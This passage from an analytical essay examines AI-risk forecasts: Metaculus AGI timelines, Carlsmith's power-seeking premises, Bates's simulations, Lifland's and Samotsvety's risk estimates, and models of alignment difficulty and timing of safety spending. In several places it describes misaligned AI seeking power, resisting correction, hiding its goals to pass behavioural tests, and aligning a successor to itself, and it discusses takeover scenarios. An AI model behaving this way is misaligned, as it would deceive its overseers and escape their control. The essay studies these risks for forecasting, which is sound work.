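His comparison is informal. He chose the examples, his own forecasts are among those he scores, and company leaders rarely state probabilities that anyone can grade. Leaders also see their companies' unreleased models, which helps them forecast the next year but probably helps much less with forecasts for 2050.

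Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated how quickly it would master well-defined tests. Those errors are a reason to move LEAP's 2050 median for AGI earlier, but they don't show by how much, because LEAP defines AGI in terms of real jobs.

The errors are even weaker evidence about the risk once AGI exists. Among tournament participants, the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of existential risk. So few of those questions were about AI that the institute could easily have missed a real correlation. The resolved questions also tested mostly how fast things would change, while the two sides disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do, and someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly might still be wrong about that. More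 of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

### Metaculus and the drift towards earlier dates

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their answers at any time, so its medians respond to news faster than those of occasional surveys. The site has two long-running questions about AGI, one with looser criteria ("weakly general AI") and one with stricter criteria that include robotics.

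| | Looser criteria | Stricter criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Median on 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Median in late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

On the day the tournament closed in 2022, its superforecasters forecast that advanced AI would arrive in 2060, using criteria that fell between those of the two Metaculus questions. Their date was at least twenty years later than the dates forecast by Metaculus users, who had much the same public evidence.

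Since then the stricter date has moved about eight years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecaster, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. A forecaster who learned only that another year had passed without AGI would move her date later, so the other evidence forecasters saw must have more than offset this effect. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have been adjusting too slowly, because someone who expects the next piece of news to shorten her timeline should shorten it now.

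The forecast date for the looser question has ended up close to where it was in 2022, although AI has advanced enormously since then. One possible explanation is that a question with several fixed tests can stay open because one test is awkward or because nobody has run it. In that case, the date reflects how the question was worded more than how hard general AI is to build.

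## Carlsmith's chain of premises and the effect of uncertain inputs

The panels mostly asked for the risk of catastrophe as a single number, which mixes the difficulty of building AI with the difficulty of making it safe. Joe Carlsmith separated the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He broke one path to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get a risk of about 5% by 2070.

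The report is about AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. This AI also makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough to foresee what it would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls this an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power helps with almost any objective, so he worries that a system with the wrong objectives would seek power and resist correction.

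### Six premises

Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
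| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubted the second premise because specialised systems that don't plan might do most of the valuable work. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning before the trillion-dollar damage in the fourth premise. Damage on that scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from the end of human control, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%.

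### Where the two difficulties enter

The difficulty of building advanced AI affects Carlsmith's forecast through his first premise. He based the 65% probability he gave that premise partly on the work of Cotra and Davidson, so it also relies on their assumptions about how much computation AI needs and how fast developers would get it.

The third premise compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with the difficulty of building misaligned ones that people would still want to use. Alignment could take an enormous amount of work and the premise could still be false, if misaligned systems behaved too badly for anyone to want them. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that might kill their cat, for example. The danger comes from systems that behave well enough to be useful and seek power later. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system with no tendency to seek power.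 He was much less sure it would be that difficult to build one that never sought power in the circumstances it actually met, since developers could limit its abilities, watch it closely and train it hard against any power-seeking they could see.

Changing these two premises and leaving the other four alone gives:

| First premise (capability) | Total if the third premise (alignment) is 20% | If it is 40% | If it is 80% |
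|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 65% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

Halving the probability of either premise halves the total. But the first probability has less room to rise, so even a forecaster who is certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 gets only 7.9% if the other probabilities stay the same. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which earlier timelines alone could not have produced, but he did not publish new probabilities for the premises.

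Anyone whose median for advanced AI is now in the 2030s would put the first premise well above 65%. The commercial success of AI agents since 2021 is also evidence for the second premise. If both premises were certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stayed the same, the overall probability of catastrophe would be 9.9%.

### The 2070 deadline

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. His argument doesn't need a deadline, and this one hides three things.

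A change in the estimated difficulty of building advanced AI affects the first premise only if it moves some of the probability of arrival across 2070. A forecaster who moves ten percentage points from the 2060s to the 2030s leaves the premise at 65%, although alignment researchers would have about thirty fewer years to work in those cases. Carlsmith considered the time available when he chose 40% for the third premise, remarking that fifty years is a long time to make progress. With arrival certain, the total would be 7.9%, but it would rise to 11.9% if much earlier arrival also raised the third premise to 60%.

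The deadline also leaves less time for the later premises to come true if AI arrives late. An APS system that first becomes affordable in 2069 has one year to be deployed, do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity. Someone who expects AI in the 2060s should therefore give these premises lower probabilities than someone who expects it in the 2030s, even if both think catastrophe equally likely in the end.

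Finally, like any end date, 2070 leaves out later risk. If APS systems still arrived eventually in the 35% of cases where they are not feasible by then, and were just as dangerous, the total risk would eventually rise by another 2.8 percentage points.

### Errors in a long chain

Like the product of the ten steps to AGI, Carlsmith's overall probability is sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Lowering the probability of every premise by five percentage points gives 3.0%, and raising each by five gives 8.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

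Carlsmith names several reasons why a chain like this might give too low a probability. People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise pushes the total down. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, since someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

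As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement only weakly supports the estimate. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he granted that chains of premises raise these problems but did not think people should stop breaking claims into parts. A forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion may not notice how many things must be true for it to hold.

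Carlsmith also had doubts that point towards a lower risk. He thought the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and suspected that visions of this kind usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He admitted that unclear concepts, such as planning, might be misleading him. Most of the people he talked to about the subject were friends and colleagues who had come to it because they were worried. No single premise captures these doubts, so he tried to allow for them across his probabilities, but could do so only roughly.

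### Bates's simulated worlds

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates argued that this hides how likely the risk is to be very low. Bates entered the paper in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted to know whether its views on AI were wrong. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built, and said that an estimate as low as 3% would greatly change its plans.

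Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has seen any aliens. Multiplying average estimates of each factor suggests that the universe should be full of civilisations. But if some of the factors might be tiny, there is also a good chance that it contains no others, so seeing none should not be surprising even if the average is billions.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to get a range for each of Carlsmith's premises. Of these, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates assumed that someone builds AGI, set no deadline, and added a premise to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to cause a catastrophe. On average, respondents gave a 73% chance that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, against Carlsmith's 40%. Multiplying the averages for all six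 premises gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. For the self-described experts the risk was 29.6%, mainly because they were more pessimistic about stopping a misaligned AI that had begun to gain power.

Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds. For each world, he drew one respondent's answer at random for every premise and multiplied the answers to get the risk. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The central estimate, based on the geometric mean of the odds across the worlds, was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%, and that people who worry about AI had been systematically overestimating it.

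Many worlds come out safe because a single low draw makes the whole product low. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change the result. A high draw can make up for a low one in a sum, but it can make up for little in a product because a probability can't go above 100%.

### What uncertainty does to the mean

This explains why most of the simulated worlds are safe, but it doesn't show that the expected risk is lower. If the probabilities of the premises are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means.

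Bates gave a small example in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. Two premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%, so each has a mean of 18%. If they are independent, there are four equally likely worlds, with risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. Three of the four risks are below 1%, but the fourth raises the mean to 3.2%, the same risk a forecaster would calculate if she knew that both premises had a probability of 18%.

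Correlation changes the mean. For two uncertain premises X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if the premises tend to be high or low together. In Bates's example:

| How the two premises are related | Mean risk | Median risk | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known to be 18% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Uncertain and independent | 3.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
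| Uncertain, with a correlation of 0.5 | 4.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Always high or low together | 5.5% | Anywhere from 0.09% to 10.9% | 1.0% |

Uncertainty lowers the median and the geometric mean but does not change the mean. Adding positive correlation raises the mean but barely changes the geometric mean, so someone who looks only at the geometric mean column would miss the increase.

As with the ten steps to AGI, a forecaster can allow for correlation by raising her probability for the second premise once she assumes the first. If the two always move together, the second probability rises from 18% to 30.5%, and 18% × 30.5% gives the correct 5.5%. If she leaves it at 18%, which is the first error Carlsmith warned about, she gets 3.2%.

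Premises about AI could easily be correlated. If developers are careless, for instance, they are more likely both to release a misaligned system and to respond badly when it causes damage. Bates acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle" to correlation, and thought a better statistician could fix this.

The sampling also discards any correlation within each person's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 50% to all six premises and another gives 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1.6% and 74%, which average 38%. Drawing each answer at random from either person gives a mean of only 14.5%, because most of the simulated worlds mix the two people's answers. This may partly explain why Bates's respondents gave an average risk of 23% when asked for it directly, while the mean across the simulated worlds was 9.65%.

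Because the draws were independent, the 9.65% should have matched the product of the average answers, which was 18.7%. A reader realised that the averages in Bates's table were geometric means of the odds, which come out higher than ordinary means when most of the answers are high. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from averaging the answers in one way and the simulated worlds in another, and none of it shows that uncertainty lowers the expected risk.

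### Choosing a summary

In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader who worked at the foundation behind the contest but did not judge it argued that the fund should use the ordinary mean, because it had asked for fair betting odds. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, so a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so a gambler who relied on it would turn the bet down. The same reasoning applies to a funder deciding whether to pay for something that would remove the risk.

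Another reader pointed out that the 1.6% contradicted Bates's own results. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds the risk was above 35%, so the overall probability of catastrophe must be at least 2.7%, even if the risk in all the other worlds is zero.

Bates replied that there was no principled reason to prefer one average over another for this purpose, and that the essay was about the distribution. A reader asked how 1.6% could be consistent with survey answers that multiply to a high risk. Bates said that most respondents were wrong, because they had given single numbers where there was real uncertainty, and low possibilities compound while high ones do not. The critics were right about the probability that catastrophe happens. Bates's argument about compounding is true of the median, but it is no reason to expect fewer catastrophes.

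The geometric mean of the odds is better justified when several equally informed people have estimated the same thing. The reader from the foundation suggested using it to pool the answers on each premise, then calculating the distribution of the total risk and taking its arithmetic mean. The simplest version, which multiplies the pooled answers, gives the 18.7% in Bates's table. Bates had changed every answer of 0% to 1%, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero.

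The median is useful to someone who wants to know whether the risk is probably above or below a threshold, but the whole distribution matters to someone who can find out more before acting. Bates compared this to buying a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and about 1% if he didn't. Until the buyer knows who did it, she should value insurance as if the risk were 10%. But she should find out first, because she would sell or rewire the house if it were dangerous and do almost nothing if it were safe.

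Bates therefore recommended spending much more on learning which kind of world we live in. Almost no simulated world with a risk above 35% had a probability of 20% or less that alignment is much harder, so good evidence that alignment is easy would be very reassuring. Bates thought learning whether people could contain a misaligned AI would be even more useful.

The reader from the foundation noted in the *Dissolving AI Risk* discussion that the survey can't show how much of the risk people could reduce. Suppose three-quarters of experts think alignment is almost hopeless and the rest think it is trivial. They may be disagreeing about how hard alignment is for anyone who attempts it, in which case safety work would change little whoever is right. But if alignment would be easy for well-funded companies and impossible for everyone else, the experts may be disagreeing about who will build AGI.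 A government could then greatly lower the risk by controlling who can build it.

### One route or many

Bates's distribution also depends on the assumption that catastrophe requires every premise. A critic in the *Dissolving AI Risk* discussion thought that a survey about such a chain was bound to give a low number, because many respondents would answer near 50% to avoid seeming overconfident, or would forget to assume that the earlier premises were true. The critic expected the same survey to give much higher numbers, probably overestimates, if it used a model in which many different failures could each lead to disaster, as the alignment researcher Nate Soares had argued.

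The structure of the model matters at least as much as the probabilities in it. If Carlsmith's path has a 5% chance and there are four other independent paths with the same chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If all five paths would lead to catastrophe in the same scenarios, the total is still 5%. A shared cause, such as careless developers, raises the risk in a model where every step must go wrong, but lowers it in a model where any one failure is enough.

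Bates answered that Carlsmith's was the only model in the literature with a probability for every step, and that uncertainty about the model's structure needed a separate essay. Bates also narrowed the conclusion to catastrophes from an AI that nobody controls, and suggested that a model with more routes to catastrophe might lower the estimate of that risk if it assigned a higher probability to deliberate misuse. The critic disagreed, because the objection had been only about takeover by misaligned AI.

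Bates merged some of the premises, leaving four. This produced fewer worlds with a very low risk but hardly changed the geometric mean. It tested the effect of the chain's length without adding other routes to catastrophe. Bates also recognised that the model assumes there will only ever be one AGI, and that containing the first would not guarantee containing the next.

The critic tentatively suggested building several models, weighting them by plausibility and averaging their probabilities. A forecaster who gives equal weight to a chain that implies 5% and a many-route model that implies 50% would estimate 27.5%. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the second model would add 4.5 points, nearly as much as Carlsmith's entire original estimate.

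## Lifland's forecast of risk by arrival date

Carlsmith's forecast gives one total risk for all arrival dates up to 2070. In September 2022 Eli Lifland forecast how the risk depends on when AI arrives. He posted his forecast on two online forums where people discuss AI risk, and asked readers for theirs. As far as he knew, no earlier survey had asked this question.

### A separate risk for each period

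Lifland divided the future into five periods. For each one, he estimated the probability that AGI arrives then and the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if it does. The last column shows the product of the two.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
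| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The total matches Lifland's overall guess of about 50% but does not independently support it, because he started from that guess and called the figures for each period a very rough translation of his intuitions. His probabilities of arrival add up to 100%, which leaves out the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI. One reader had to ask which definition of AGI he meant.

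He divided the 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe according to how hard alignment turns out to be:

- 10% for worlds where alignment is not very hard and common-sense safety efforts are enough.
- 20% for worlds where researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, probably with weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones.
- 20% for worlds where the technical work is also hard, but governments and companies coordinate to slow down, which gives researchers more time with systems that are useful to study and not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

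Lifland thought the arrival date would hardly matter if alignment was easy. He expected it to matter most in the second group, where a delay gives researchers more time. In the third group he was not sure a delay would help, because the companies leading AI development by then might not care about alignment. This is why his estimate of conditional risk falls by only five percentage points from one period to the next.

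When a reader asked whether a misaligned AGI would always cause a catastrophe, Lifland said no. He thought people would very likely have to solve alignment eventually, but the first misaligned AGI might be too weak to do that much damage.

The total risk in his split also depends heavily on how difficult alignment is. Suppose alignment is easy in 10% of cases and people always succeed in those. For the total risk to be 50%, they must succeed in 44% of the remaining cases (40 of every 90). A forecaster who raised the chance of easy alignment to 30% and kept the 44% for the rest would put the total risk at 39%.

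### Making AI harder to build

Suppose a forecaster accepts all of Lifland's conditional risks but thinks AGI is harder to build than he thought. The arrival probabilities below are illustrative and not Lifland's.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's probability | Probability if AI is harder | Lifland's contribution | Contribution if AI is harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 0% | 0.65% | 0% |
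| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 15% | 15.4% | 8.25% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 28% | 12.5% | 14% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 55% | 17.1% | 24.75% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 50.45% | 48.2% |

The median arrival date moves from about 2050 to after 2060, and the chance of AGI by 2040 falls from 37% to 17%, but the total risk falls by only 2.25 percentage points.

The risk from systems that arrive by 2040 falls much further, from 20.9% to 9.5%. Of that drop of about 11.4 points, 9.15 points move to later periods. A forecaster could therefore correctly report that the risk had more than halved if she counted only systems arriving by 2040, or that it had barely changed if she set no end date.

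The total risk can't change much because it is a weighted average of the five conditional risks. A forecaster who accepts Lifland's conditional risks must put the total risk between 45% and 65%, however hard she thinks AGI is to build, unless she thinks it may never arrive.

A steeper fall in conditional risk would make the arrival date matter more. Number the periods from 1 to 5, and suppose the conditional risk falls by s percentage points from each period to the next. Then

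change in total risk = −s × (change in the average period number)

The harder timeline raises the average period number by 0.45, from 3.91 to 4.36. Lifland's conditional risk drops five points from each period to the next, so the total risk falls by 2.25 points. If the conditional risk dropped 15 points each period, the total would fall by 6.75 points. For example, conditional risks of 80, 65, 50, 35 and 20% would give a total of 36.4% with Lifland's timeline and 29.6% with the harder one.

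### How other forecasters answered

About 40 people answered each question in Lifland's poll, and at least one voted twice by accident because the poll appeared on both forums. Compared with Lifland, most respondents thought the risk would fall faster as the arrival date got later. Their median estimate of the risk was about 87% if advanced AI arrived before 2025 and about 34% if it arrived after 2060.

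The next table applies three timelines to several sets of answers. The first is Lifland's, and the second is the one above in which AI is harder to build. In the third, also illustrative, AI is easier to build, and AGI has a 60% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2030, 25% in the 2030s, 10% between 2040 and 2060, and 5% later. The totals are not the respondents' own forecasts, because each respondent had a different timeline in mind.

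| Respondent | Conditional risk in the five periods (%) | Total, Lifland's timeline | Total, harder AI | Total, easier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65, 60, 55, 50, 45 | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Median answers | 87, 74, 65, 46, 34 | 49% | 43% | 67% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95, 90, 75, 50, 50 | 61% | 55% | 80% |
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | 73, 53, 41, 30, 28 | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| A respondent with a very steep fall | 75, 67, 50, 20, 10 | 29% | 20% | 55% |
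| A respondent who feared late arrival | 25, 18, 15, 35, 45 | 32% | 37% | 20% |

On Lifland's timeline, his answers and the median answers give almost the same total risk. But going from a timeline where AI is harder to build to one where it is easier adds 9 points to his total and 24 to the median respondent's. Two people who agree on a single figure for the risk may therefore react very differently to news that AI is progressing quickly.

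Two respondents gave a higher risk for arrival after 2060 than for arrival before 2025. The table shows the one who gave an answer for every period. Evidence that AI is hard to build would raise that respondent's overall estimate of the risk.

The poll is weak evidence of how steep the fall is. These forums attract people who already worry about AI, and respondents chose whether to take part. They also gave all five answers together, which may have encouraged them to make their estimates decline smoothly. The poll does show that even people who take the risk seriously disagreed about how much a delay would help.

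### Samotsvety's forecasts

In the same month, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that Lifland had started with Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin, published answers to five related questions. The foundation behind the contest that Bates entered had asked three of them. Eleven members took part, and most had at least read Carlsmith's report. For each question, Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

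| Question | All 11 | The five less engaged members | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before such AI exists | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

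The five less engaged members thought AGI by 2100 was slightly more likely than the whole group did, but they gave a much lower risk of catastrophe if it arrives by then. Expecting AGI later therefore can't explain why they were less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same among its superforecasters.

The forecasters had read the same report and discussed it together over several weeks, but they still disagreed, and far more about risk than about whether AGI would arrive this century. Their highest and lowest odds of AGI by 2100 differ by a factor of about five, while their highest and lowest odds of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 differ by a factor of almost 1,200.

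Lifland's 2022 figures imply a 54% risk given AGI by 2060, higher than his group's 38% given AGI by 2070. He also gave a 35% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. This can be consistent with his total risk of 50%, because the 50% has no end date and covers every existential catastrophe that AI causes. Lifland said he considered catastrophes other than misaligned takeover a non-negligible part of the risk.

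Lifland trusted his group's figures more than an average of superforecasters, though he acknowledged a bias. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 1% and 38%.

### What Lifland has said since

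AGI did not arrive before 2025, so the first of Lifland's five periods no longer applies. Removing it and rescaling the others lowers his total from 50.45% to 50.3%. His views on timing have changed far more than this rescaling reflects. If he still held his 2022 conditional risks, the early arrival that he and his colleagues forecast in November 2026 would put his total in the high fifties.

Lifland may no longer hold these views. *P(doom)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article that lists such estimates, gives his as about 35–40% and cites a February 2023 interview. The list doesn't include the outcome or period he had in mind, so his estimate may be lower than the earlier 50% because the question was narrower, not because he changed his mind.

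In an interview that AXRP released in August 2026, Lifland gave no overall figure. He said he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well, and that he would like someone to produce a high-quality forecast of its difficulty. He thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would require very little of it. The risk of existential catastrophe could still be high, because such a catastrophe does not require extinction.

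Lifland was also not confident in the route that relies on coordination. While writing *AI 2027*, the team tried to produce a good ending in which alignment takes longer to solve than a slowdown of two or three months would allow, but they had trouble finding political assumptions that seemed realistic. The good ending they published requires a lot of luck.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what the team thinks governments should do instead. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its creators give only a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. Even in that case, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

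That figure suggests that a planned delay would do far more good than an equally long delay caused by difficult research. The *P(doom)* list puts Kokotajlo's overall estimate in April 2025 at 70–80%. If the risk without the plan is 70%, each ten-point increase in the probability that the plan is followed lowers the total risk by 5.5 percentage points. In Lifland's 2022 forecast, moving ten points of probability from arrival in the late 2020s to arrival in the 2030s lowers the total risk by half a point. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two people's numbers and assumes that both of Kokotajlo's estimates refer to the same outcome. Much of the benefit would also come from other parts of the plan, such as making AI projects transparent to rival governments, rather than from the extra ten years.

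### Estimating how hard alignment is

Capability forecasters can extend a trend, but Lifland knows of nothing comparable for alignment. He has worked on a very simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computation a company spends on alignment, compared with what it would spend on capabilities at full speed, and on how well its leaders make decisions. He thinks a useful model would also have to do the hard part, which is to estimate which goals a given training process could produce and how strongly developers can select among them by changing the training data, testing the system and correcting what they catch. Without those estimates, even a detailed simulation would rest on guesses.

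Most people who describe alignment difficulty sort the possibilities into broad levels. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves and should not build one.

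Lifland's 10% for easy alignment corresponds roughly to the optimistic scenario, and his other successes belong to the intermediate one. The failures, to which he gives a 50% chance, could belong to the intermediate or the pessimistic scenario. If most of them come from a problem that nobody could solve, more safety research would prevent few of them, and only a decision not to build the AI would help.

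The Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah drew a similar scale as a graph, on which alignment might be trivial, as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or as hard as P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that researchers have seen little evidence against the Apollo level. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he thinks the problem is at one of the two easiest levels, and he expects them to succeed. He worries about problems that are harder to detect.

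This limits what good test results can show. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that alignment is easy. She expects a new model to pass its behavioural tests 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard, since a misaligned model may also behave well when people are watching. A pass raises her estimate only to about 12%, while a failure lowers it to under 3%. Many passes would together be strong evidence only if each test checked something new, and a model that can hide its goals from one test may be able to hide them from the next. Anthropic made a related point in 2023, when it warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful.

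*How difficult is AI Alignment?* presents another scale of difficulty, from simple mistakes in a system's goals to systems that deceive their developers or manipulate their own training. At higher levels, checking whether a system is aligned is harder, and alignment research overlaps less with the research that makes AI more capable. This may be one reason forecasters disagree about the value of a delay. At the easy end, companies would solve much of the problem while making products that people want to use, so alignment would advance along with capabilities whenever AGI arrived. The arrival date would matter more at the hard end, because alignment would need separate work.

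The risk depends on how well people respond as well as on how difficult the problem is, because they may fail at a problem they could have solved. One critic of Hubinger disputed his confidence about the steam-engine level, arguing that governments and AI developers would fail even there unless they began to take extinction risk more seriously. An alignment researcher estimates a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle work for broadly superhuman AI, but still considers it fairly likely that AI will take over because developers apply those methods badly.

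The acceleration of AI research in 2026 bears on one part of Lifland's split, the hope that weaker AIs will help align stronger ones. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic makes it more plausible that AI can do some useful research. But METR measured capability benchmarks, so its result does not show that alignment research has sped up as much, and faster capability research leaves less time for alignment. The roughly 60 self-selected respondents to one survey still disagreed over whether automated alignment research was a genuine strategy or merely a hope. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

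Automated research could also align new AIs to the AI doing the research instead of to people. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI aligns its successor to itself on almost the first attempt, although its human developers had failed to align it to themselves. When AXRP's host asked why alignment should be so much easier for the AI, Lifland said that it might put at least a thousand times as much skilled thought into the problem as human researchers could, and might only need to pass on goals it already had. If he is right, handing alignment research to AI helps people only after they have aligned the first AI they trust with the work.

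## Whether alignment work is finished before advanced AI arrives

Lifland estimates a slightly lower risk of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives in each later period, because he expects a later arrival to give alignment researchers more time. How much the extra time helps depends on how much work alignment needs and how much people will do before advanced AI exists, and both are unknown.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared the value of extra safety work for AI that arrives soon, within 20 years, and for AI that arrives later, in 20 to 70 years. He applied his log-uniform model of difficulty to AI safety. An extra unit of work is then worth less when other people will do a lot. Far more people will have time to contribute if AI arrives later. This gives

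value of work for soon / value of work for later = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

where p is the probability of arrival in that period, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early arrival looked much less likely, but work aimed at it was still worth about three times as much.

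That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and a 1% increase today persists forever. Work aimed at later arrival was then about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. He thought the truth was somewhere in between and tentatively concluded that people were neglecting early arrival. The estimates were very loose, and the first formula gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest ratios and 153 with the highest.

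His "soon" period ends in 2035. The median ratio of 0.22 implies that his colleagues gave AI an 18% chance of arriving by then, assuming it arrived within 70 years. A forecaster who now puts that chance at 50% and keeps the colleagues' other estimates would get 15 from the first calculation and 3 from the second, so both results would favour preparing for early arrival.

The estimate that r is ten times larger for later arrival also suggests how much a delay of decades might help. If the difficulty of alignment is log-uniform over four orders of magnitude, ten times as much work raises the chance of solving it by 25 percentage points. Lifland's conditional risk falls by a similar amount, 20 points, between his earliest and latest periods.

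### Spending before an unknown deadline

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly funders should spend if they don't know when AGI will arrive. Money spent now helps if AGI comes early, while money saved earns a return and can pay for more work if AGI comes late.

A user of their model enters a timeline as two dates with probabilities. The user sets the difficulty of success by entering the chance that things would go well if AGI arrived this year (25% for "easy", 10% for "medium", 4% for "hard") and how steeply that chance rises with further work. By default, funders start with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

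They can buy research or influence over AI developers. Returns diminish, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Both purchases also lose value. Research loses about 3% a year, while influence halves in less than three years as other companies overtake the ones that funders have influence over. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. The model then looks for the spending schedule that maximises

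U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance of success if it does. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. Without the discount, the formula is the identity from the first section with success in place of catastrophe. Cook and Corlouer solve the optimization problem with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time.

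The model recommended spending these average shares of capital each year until 2030:

| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

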